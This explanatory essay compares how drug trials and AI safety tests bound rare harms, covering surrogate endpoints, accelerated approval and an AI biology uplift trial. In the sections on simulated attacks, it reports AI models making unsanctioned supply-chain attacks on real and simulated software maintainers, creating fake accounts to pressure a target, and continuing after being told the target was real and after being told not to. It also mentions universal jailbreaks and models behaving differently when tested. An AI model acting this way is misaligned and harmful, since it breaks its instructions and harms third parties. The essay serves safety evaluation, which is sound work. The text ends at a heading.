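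Trial designers also name one primary endpoint in advance. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance findings also appear when analysts split the patients into enough groups. Researchers demonstrated this in ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, by dividing the patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths overall but appeared slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra.

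Finally, the designers set the number of patients according to the smallest benefit they want to be able to detect. For an outcome measured on a scale, with a power of 0.9 and the usual significance threshold, each group needs about

21 × (standard deviation ÷ effect sought)²

patients, where the standard deviation measures how much patients' results vary. If results vary by 10 points and the designers are looking for a 5-point benefit, they need 84 patients in each group. To detect a benefit of 2.5 points they need 336. The formula contains nothing about how the drug works. It also contains nothing about harm, and a trial that is large enough to show a benefit may be far too small to reveal a rare injury.

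### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of the people who take it, and that *n* people take it in trials. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them has liver failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

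Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no cases occur in *n* people, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may well be zero.

In 1994 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements, issued a guideline (E1) on how many people should take a drug before its release. It covers drugs that people take long-term for conditions that don't threaten life. Companies are usually expected to test such a drug on about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and at least 100 who take it for a year.

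| Length of exposure | People | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 3 in 100 |

If a million people then take the drug, a harm that affected nobody in the database could still injure 2,000 of them. For a harm that takes most of a year to appear, the figure is 30,000. The guideline provides for larger databases, but only when someone already has a particular reason for concern.

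A harm that affects one person in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 people, and one that affects one in 10,000 has an 86% chance. A single case may not be enough to identify the harm, because reviewers could reasonably attribute it to chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a one-in-1,000 harm, a company would need to test about 6,300 people.

The rule of three also overstates what trials can detect, because it applies to events that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks, by contrast, are common even without it. If 1% of a trial's patients would have one each year anyway and the drug raised this to 1.5%, a million users would have 5,000 extra heart attacks a year. A trial would need about 10,400 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

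Companies can run trials of this size when they know what to look for. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, reached the US market in 1998. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, as did one of about 4,600 who received placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999, once it was clear that the vaccine caused roughly one case per 10,000 infants. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial in more than 60,000 infants and gave the vaccine to about half of them. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants. Neither trial found an increase in intussusception, but later monitoring found roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants.

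### People and years that trials leave out

The bound of 3/*n* holds only for people like those in the trial. Companies tend to exclude patients who have other illnesses or take several other medicines, because their complications would make the results harder to interpret. They also usually exclude pregnant women to protect the fetus.

Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, went on sale in Britain in 1980. Arthritis mainly affects older people, who turned out to clear the drug much more slowly than younger adults. It built up in their blood, and some died of liver and kidney failure. The UK regulator suspended the drug's licence in 1982, after doctors had reported dozens of deaths. A study of how older people cleared the drug, done early enough to change the dose, would have helped a great deal to prevent this, even without a theory of how the drug relieved pain.

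Short trials miss harms that take years to appear, however many people take part. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 researchers in Chicago published a controlled trial in about 1,600 women, which found that the drug did not work, but doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 other researchers linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it, and later estimates put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The Chicago trial was well designed, but it could not have found a cancer that appeared about two decades later in the participants' daughters.

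### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can use the same design to study what people do with an AI model. In an uplift trial, they give a randomly chosen group access to a model and measure how much better that group performs a task than people without access. A main worry about frontier models is that they might teach laboratory skills to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written biology questions, but a person with good written instructions may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish.

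Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people in Massachusetts, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block some dangerous requests, were off.

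The study's design is fairly close to that of a good drug trial. Hong and colleagues registered the primary endpoint in advance, and an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from, because two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together.

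The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

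Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison excludes people after random assignment, which can bias the result. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

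The main result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also designed the trial to show that an effect exists, as a drug company would, but a regulator deciding whether to release a model needs to know that any harmful effect is small. If 6.6% of people would finish with or without AI, a trial would need just over 600 people in each group, about eight times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of ruling out even a doubling of that rate.

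The result also concerns old models. The trial began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Two newer models came out during the trial, so participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. The newest model dates from August 2025, six months before the results appeared. A drug company can spend years on a trial because the drug will not change, but an eight-week trial of an AI model can be out of date before anyone has analysed the data. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because people are becoming better at using the models.

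### Simulated attacks

An uplift trial measures what people do with a model's help. Testers also need to know what a model will do when it works alone for hours with access to a computer, and they can test this without human participants.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned that models had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations outside a test. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, in which AISI was using seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on.

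AISI then built a test for this behaviour, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). An AI model wrote 100 scenarios in which the model under test has a hard cybersecurity puzzle to solve and is told which machines it may attack. Its earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have internet access that nobody mentioned. There is no real network, and another AI model invents the response to each command. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each. To see what the model itself would do, they turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks.

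GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%. The still older GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3% and describes these as completed attacks, but the count also includes attempts that the simulated project owner blocked. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

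In November, AISI published results for eight models on a set of 100 such scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
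| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

AISI chose situations likely to provoke an attack and removed a safeguard that would probably have stopped many of them, so these percentages do not forecast how often the models would attack anyone in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra also wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had taken them to be real. Souly and colleagues still find its behaviour concerning, because the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets existed, and because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

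OpenAI's own tests ranked its two models in the opposite order. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in web browsing and office work. Both sets of results could be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol on everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking puzzle with an apparent way out. A failure rate depends on the tasks tested, so a regulator who sees only one rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

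### From test runs to a million tasks a day

The rule of three applies to AI tests as it does to drug trials. If a developer runs 3,000 tests of a model and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If users then give the model a million tasks a day, the tests are compatible with as many as 1,000 failures a day.

How much this matters depends on the failure. A thousand clumsy answers a day would be tolerable in most products, but not a thousand attacks on other people's software. The developer would need three million failure-free test runs to lower the bound to one failure a day.

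OpenAI's simulation gives a measured rate to compare with this hypothetical one. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600. At a million similar tasks a day, that would mean about 630 flags daily, or anywhere from about 430 to 880 allowing for chance. Some flags are false alarms, and the monitor can miss real failures. Even so, a model that clearly improves on its predecessor can still misbehave hundreds of times a day because so many people use it.

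The calculation requires the test runs to be independent, and often they aren't. If a model makes no attack in 500 runs, five in each of 100 scenarios, treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its attack rate. But if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the four repeats add nothing, so the developer has only 100 independent cases and the bound is 3%. Real models fall somewhere in between, so a new scenario usually provides more evidence than another run of an old one.

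### When test cases do not resemble use

The bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the model will be used in after release. Drug trials violate this assumption when they leave out older patients. AI tests violate it in more ways, some of them more serious.

Users can search for a model's weaknesses. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 ordinary attempts, someone who tries once will rarely see it, but someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of hitting it. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate measured in testing becomes a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use. The search can also be automated. In February 2026 AISI described a technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards for many different requests, and reported that it worked against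 the best-defended systems. Medicines don't have this problem, because looking for a rare side effect doesn't make it common. It is therefore sensible to have skilled people attack the model before release and to record how much effort they needed, which is more informative here than a failure rate.

Real tasks can also differ from the tests without anyone intending harm. Suppose the tests resemble 99% of the tasks users bring, and the model never fails on those but fails one time in 20 on the remaining 1%. At a million tasks a day, that is 500 failures a day, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations don't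 systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The mix of tasks also shifts over time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Testing conditions can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it would be in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked models to break into the simulated network of a fictional research company. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network was easier to attack because it had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, one standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have done better with a larger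 budget, better supporting software or a human guide. AISI has separately found that raising the limit on the computing power a model may use changes how capable it appears. A failure under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that the model would also fail for a determined user with more money.

If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently when it does, its behaviour in tests is not a fair sample of its behaviour after release, even if the test tasks exactly match the ones it will be given then.

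These problems all concern the step from tests to use, and a larger sample does not solve any of them. A result of no failures in 3,000 runs supports conclusions about the population of tasks from which the testers drew the 3,000. The developer has to argue separately, in the safety case, that the result also applies to the public release.

### What AI tests do better

AI tests have advantages over drug trials, and the most obvious is cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run to break into the simulated company. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, less than 2% of even the low estimate of $30 million for a pivotal drug trial. Three million runs would cost about $500 million, so testing long tasks can still become expensive, but most tests are far shorter than this one. Testers can also spend the money where it helps most, using a tool published by AISI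 that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

Testers can also run the same AI model through the same situation repeatedly, change one thing, and compare the results. No drug trial can observe a patient in the same situation both with and without the drug. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Since nothing else in the set-up had changed, the sentence very probably caused the drop. Adding it takes little effort, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the model still made some attempts.

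Testers can also replay an accident. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, edited the model's summary of its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. After they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model still continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

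This is evidence against one innocent explanation, that the model lacked the information. It also shows why asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues reached both findings by experiment, without explaining which internal processes produced the behaviour. After a fatal reaction, a doctor cannot go back and try a different dose on the same patient.

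Simulation also lets AI testers study conditions that would be unethical in a clinical trial. They can remove a model's safeguards, give it strong incentives to misbehave, and let a simulated attack run to the end, because no real person is harmed. A drug company can't deliberately give patients a toxic dose to find out how bad the effects are. AI testers therefore have less excuse for leaving out hard cases than drug companies have for leaving out frail patients.

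Testers still have to think of the cases to test. AISI wrote its supply-chain scenarios after models had attacked real people, a failure it discovered by accident during an exercise meant to compare two practice networks. It acknowledges that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an unsolved technical problem.

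## Stand-in measures and conditional approval

A test is easiest to interpret when it measures the outcome that matters, but that outcome is often too slow or too rare to wait for. A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, and it would be too dangerous to wait for an attack to find out whether an AI model helps people build weapons. Drug companies and AI developers therefore measure something they can observe sooner instead. In medicine this is called a surrogate endpoint, and examples include blood test results and the size of a tumour.

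The appeal of stand-in, or surrogate, measures is mostly practical. Trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive take so many resources that researchers have a strong incentive to look for smaller, shorter and cheaper ones, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* gives the example of the drug finasteride. A trial of whether it prevents deaths or symptoms from prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men. Counting cancers found by biopsy cut that number to about a third. But around 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% die of one, so a drug could reduce positive biopsies without saving anyone.

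FDA prefers trials that measure death or irreversible harm, as its June draft on effectiveness makes clear, but it accepts surrogates under certain conditions.

### What validates a surrogate

The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) sorts measurements into three groups. Validated surrogates are known to predict benefit and can support ordinary approval. Others are only "reasonably likely" to predict it and can support accelerated approval, a faster route that requires further trials. The rest can support neither kind of approval.

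Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke risk because many different kinds of drug have lowered it and also reduced strokes. Body temperature is a poor surrogate for the course of an infection. It may rise and fall with the illness, but a drug can bring down the fever without treating the infection.

So a surrogate can correlate closely with an outcome and still be useless for judging a treatment. A simple formula shows why. Let *a* be the drug's effect on the surrogate, *b* the effect that a given change in the surrogate has on the outcome, and *c* the drug's effect on the outcome by every other route. If these effects add up, then

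total effect on the outcome = *a* × *b* + *c*.

A trial that measures only the surrogate can estimate *a*. Researchers may be able to estimate *b* from studies of untreated people, but the estimate will be wrong if a third factor causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Neither kind of study provides any information about *c*.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed two criteria that together are sufficient to validate a surrogate. The surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and it must capture the drug's whole effect on the outcome, which in this notation means that *c* is zero. Fleming and DeMets point out that the first criterion is usually easy to check and the second is not.

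Cholesterol illustrates the difference. One analysis covered 50 randomised trials of older drugs, diets and other ways of lowering it. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, much as doctors had hoped, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin, which lowered cholesterol by 25%, found a 30% fall in total deaths. Lower cholesterol may well have protected the heart in all these trials, while some of the older treatments did harm in other ways.

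The best practical check is to collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and see whether treatments that changed the surrogate more also helped patients more. FDA says such data typically provide the strongest support. They are only a guide to the next drug, which could have a harmful effect of its own, so the agency finds the evidence more persuasive when the earlier drugs belong to the same or a closely related class.

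### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors have ventricular extra beats, in which a main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone gives an electric shock. Doctors also knew that people with ventricular rhythm disturbances were almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

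Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, effectively suppressed heart rhythm disturbances. The FDA approved them for patients whose disturbances were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms, but doctors prescribed them far more widely. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

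The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out. According to a copy of the trial's record published by the software company Veeva, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms, so the drugs were meant mainly to keep them alive.

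Each patient first tried the drugs openly. The researchers then randomised only the 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo, and 272 received moricizine or placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient who entered the comparison, so the conditions for testing the theory were about as favourable as possible.

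The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the trial's safety board was surprised by the data it reviewed on 11 April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped giving both drugs.

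The final death count was higher because it included more patients and some deaths not yet reported to the board. NEJM Journal Watch reports totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **26** |

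That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs killed people mostly through the kind of event they were supposed to prevent. Milder warning signs would not have revealed the danger, since the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, but the comparison with placebo left little doubt that the drugs had caused them.

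The researchers kept comparing moricizine with placebo, now in patients at higher risk of serious rhythm disturbances, but stopped in August 1991 because there were excess deaths with this drug too.

Philosophers disagree about the lesson. Jeremy Howick uses the trial to argue against reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman, whose reply Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, argues that experts had never agreed on the mechanism. The FDA and the drug companies organised a conference to decide whether suppressing extra heartbeats would be enough for approval. A cardiologist with support from several companies led it, most speakers favoured the surrogate, and the organiser prevented critical discussion. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed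 treatment.

Holman's account helps explain why a weak argument won, but even an impartial conference would have known a lot about *a*, something about *b* and almost nothing about *c*. The companies' influence mattered because it hid these gaps in knowledge.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's results to heart conditions that the participants did not have.

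### Accelerated approval, step by step

A regulator can still use an unproven surrogate if someone is required to check it afterwards. The FDA approved flosequinan, a heart failure drug, because it helped patients exercise for longer, but on condition that a trial measured deaths. The trial found that the risk of death was 1.43 times as high on the drug as on placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew flosequinan.

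The AIDS epidemic led FDA to turn this into a general route. Patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish, and in 1992 the agency issued regulations for accelerated approval. Congress wrote the route into law in 1997. As FDA describes it, the process now has five steps:

1. The company shows that the drug treats a serious or life-threatening condition and has a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. FDA will not consider the drug if a trial to confirm its benefit would be infeasible.
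2. The company provides substantial evidence that the drug changes a surrogate. It can instead use an intermediate clinical endpoint, meaning an early benefit to patients that may predict a later and more important one.
3. FDA judges whether that change is "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit that matters.
4. By the day of approval, FDA sets conditions for one or more confirmatory trials, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The label must describe the uncertainty about the benefit.
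5. If the trials confirm the benefit, the drug moves to ordinary approval. If they fail, FDA may withdraw it.

The third step depends on judgement. It requires a plausible biological link between the disease, the surrogate and the benefit, and data supporting that link. Evidence that the drug is active in the body is not enough. Knowing the mechanism helps a great deal. FDA cites high ammonia in diseases like baby KJ's as an example of a surrogate whose relation to the disease is well understood.

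The size of the change in a stand-in measure also matters, but FDA has not always insisted on a large one. Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease caused by a lack of the protein dystrophin. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal dystrophin level for benefit to be reasonably likely. FDA approved the drug in 2016 even though it produced less than 1%.

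FDA can also be strict. In September 2026 two companies withdrew an application for accelerated approval of a lung cancer drug after FDA told them their data did not meet the requirements, according to BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*. Tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients. FDA had earlier paused a larger trial of the drug because more patients than expected had died of lung inflammation, a harm that measuring tumours does not detect.

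### The 2022 reform and withdrawal

In late 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. According to RAPS, FDA counts a trial as under way if enrolment has begun, the completion date is consistent with diligent work, and the company's progress gives good reason to expect the trial to finish on time. Companies must also report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

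Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawal. FDA can use it on any of four grounds:

- the company has not carried out a required trial with due diligence
- a required trial has failed to confirm the benefit
- other evidence shows that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective
- the company has spread false or misleading promotional material

Even for an expedited withdrawal, FDA must give the company notice and an explanation, invite public comment, and allow a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy. It may also have to consult an advisory committee. FDA published draft guidance on the process in December 2024 and had not finalized it by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

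The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it, whereas a US accelerated approval continues until FDA acts to end it. A drug qualifies for the European route if its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, it meets an unmet need, the company is likely to supply fuller data later, and having the drug now is worth the risk of knowing less. The data can be incomplete in various ways, so the route is not limited to drugs judged on surrogate measures.

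Ending a conditional approval can be slow even when it expires yearly unless renewed. The EU conditionally authorised ataluren (Translarna), another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023. The authorisation ended in March 2025, after re-examinations and a request from the European Commission to look again.

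### How many approvals companies later confirmed

The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a recent analysis of that period, which found that half had converted to full approval, in a median time of 3.2 years. Some of the others still had unfinished trials, so not all of them were failures. But in 2022 a federal inspector found that 35 of 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials had missed the original completion date for those trials.

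The average time for a cancer drug to go from conditional to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. These averages may overstate the change. If the analysis grouped drugs by when FDA first approved them, the later averages leave out the slowest drugs, which are still waiting for a decision. The rise in withdrawals is better evidence of a change. FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

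Another followed on 30 September 2026, when FDA withdrew one use of Zepzelca, a treatment for small cell lung cancer. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that FDA had approved that use in 2020 and that the confirmatory trial failed to show that patients lived longer. The system worked, but the withdrawal came six years after the approval.

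Conversion to full approval is also limited evidence that a drug helps patients. A third of the cancer drugs that FDA first approved in 2013–2017 because they delayed tumour growth, and later converted to full approval, had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. Some of the trials were too small to detect longer survival, or let patients on the comparison treatment switch to the new drug, so they leave open whether those drugs lengthen life.

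### Aducanumab and Makena

FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, had run two large trials that measured memory and daily functioning, and had stopped both early because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found slower decline on the high dose in one trial but not in the other. FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval. The agency then used amyloid as a surrogate to grant accelerated approval, and three advisers resigned.

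A surrogate is meant to stand in for evidence that does not exist yet. FDA already had direct evidence on the outcome for aducanumab, and it approved the drug on the surrogate despite that evidence. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, so the trial will not show whether patients benefit. Two later amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials. Amyloid may therefore be a better surrogate than critics thought in 2021, but these results do not show that aducanumab worked.

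FDA had trouble getting Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth early, off the market. In a trial of 463 women, about 37% of those who received the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011, treating later delivery as a surrogate for healthier babies. Results from the confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Delivery before 35 weeks was about as common with the drug as with placebo (11.0% and 11.5%), as were death or serious complications in newborns (5.6% and 5.0%).

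FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023, about four years after the result. The company argued that the trial had enrolled mostly women outside the United States, who were at lower risk. The argument had some merit, but the approval had helped to keep US enrollment low, because US women could get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of placebo.

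Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three contested withdrawals in the history of the programme.

| Drug | Use | Time from proposal to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin | Breast cancer | 11 months |
| Makena | Preventing early birth | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | Multiple myeloma | 7 months |

The FDA used the new procedure only for Pepaxto. The result is encouraging, but Pepaxto had already been off the US market for about two years, so the company had no sales there to protect. Nobody yet knows how well the procedure would work on a profitable drug with loyal patients.

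Those drugs are the hardest to withdraw. Once a drug is approved, the company no longer loses sales when a trial runs late, and finishing the trial can only put sales at risk. Patients who believe the drug is helping them will campaign to keep it, and officials who withdraw it have to admit that their earlier judgement was mistaken. Eteplirsen was still on sale a decade after its approval, although the manufacturer had missed the deadline for confirmatory data. Deadlines slip outside accelerated approval too. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies FDA orders after approving drugs and devices are behind schedule or overdue.

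Unclear results make it even harder for regulators to act. Confirmatory trials of Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed in 2024, but a comparison with records of untreated patients looked favourable. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. It asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug in 2025, after finding further safety problems.

### Capability thresholds as surrogates

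AI developers rely on surrogates whenever they use a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, to judge how much harm it might cause. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards must apply.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined its Critical level for cybersecurity partly as the ability of a model with suitable tools to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at this level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. The threshold therefore determined what safeguards the release needed, not whether Astra would be released. The case for safety then rested on tests of those safeguards, and these tests are surrogates too.

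Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help in creating new ones that could do far more damage. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. No single test score can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has to weigh a mixture of evidence, as FDA does when it decides whether a stand-in measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but Anthropic is judging a product it wants to sell.

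Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can mislead, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| How the surrogate misleads | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| It is associated with the outcome but not on the path that causes it | A model answers written biology questions well, but novices fail because of poor laboratory technique |
| The product changes only the path being measured | A safeguard blocks requests for attack code, but criminals use the model to write deceptive emails |
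| The product acts on a path that the surrogate misses | A model finds few new software flaws but makes it much faster to exploit known ones |
| The product has unexpected effects of its own | Testers measure what people could do with a model, and the model attacks someone without being asked |

Capability has one advantage over most medical surrogates. If a certain kind of attack is impossible without a certain capability, then showing that a model lacks it rules out that contribution to harm, even if many models that have it are never used to hurt anyone. A low score can therefore be reassuring even if scores don't predict harm accurately at every level. This holds only if the capability is necessary and the test would have detected it. A high score is harder to interpret, because harm also requires a willing attacker, access to the model and a failure of safeguards.

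### Whether anyone has validated them

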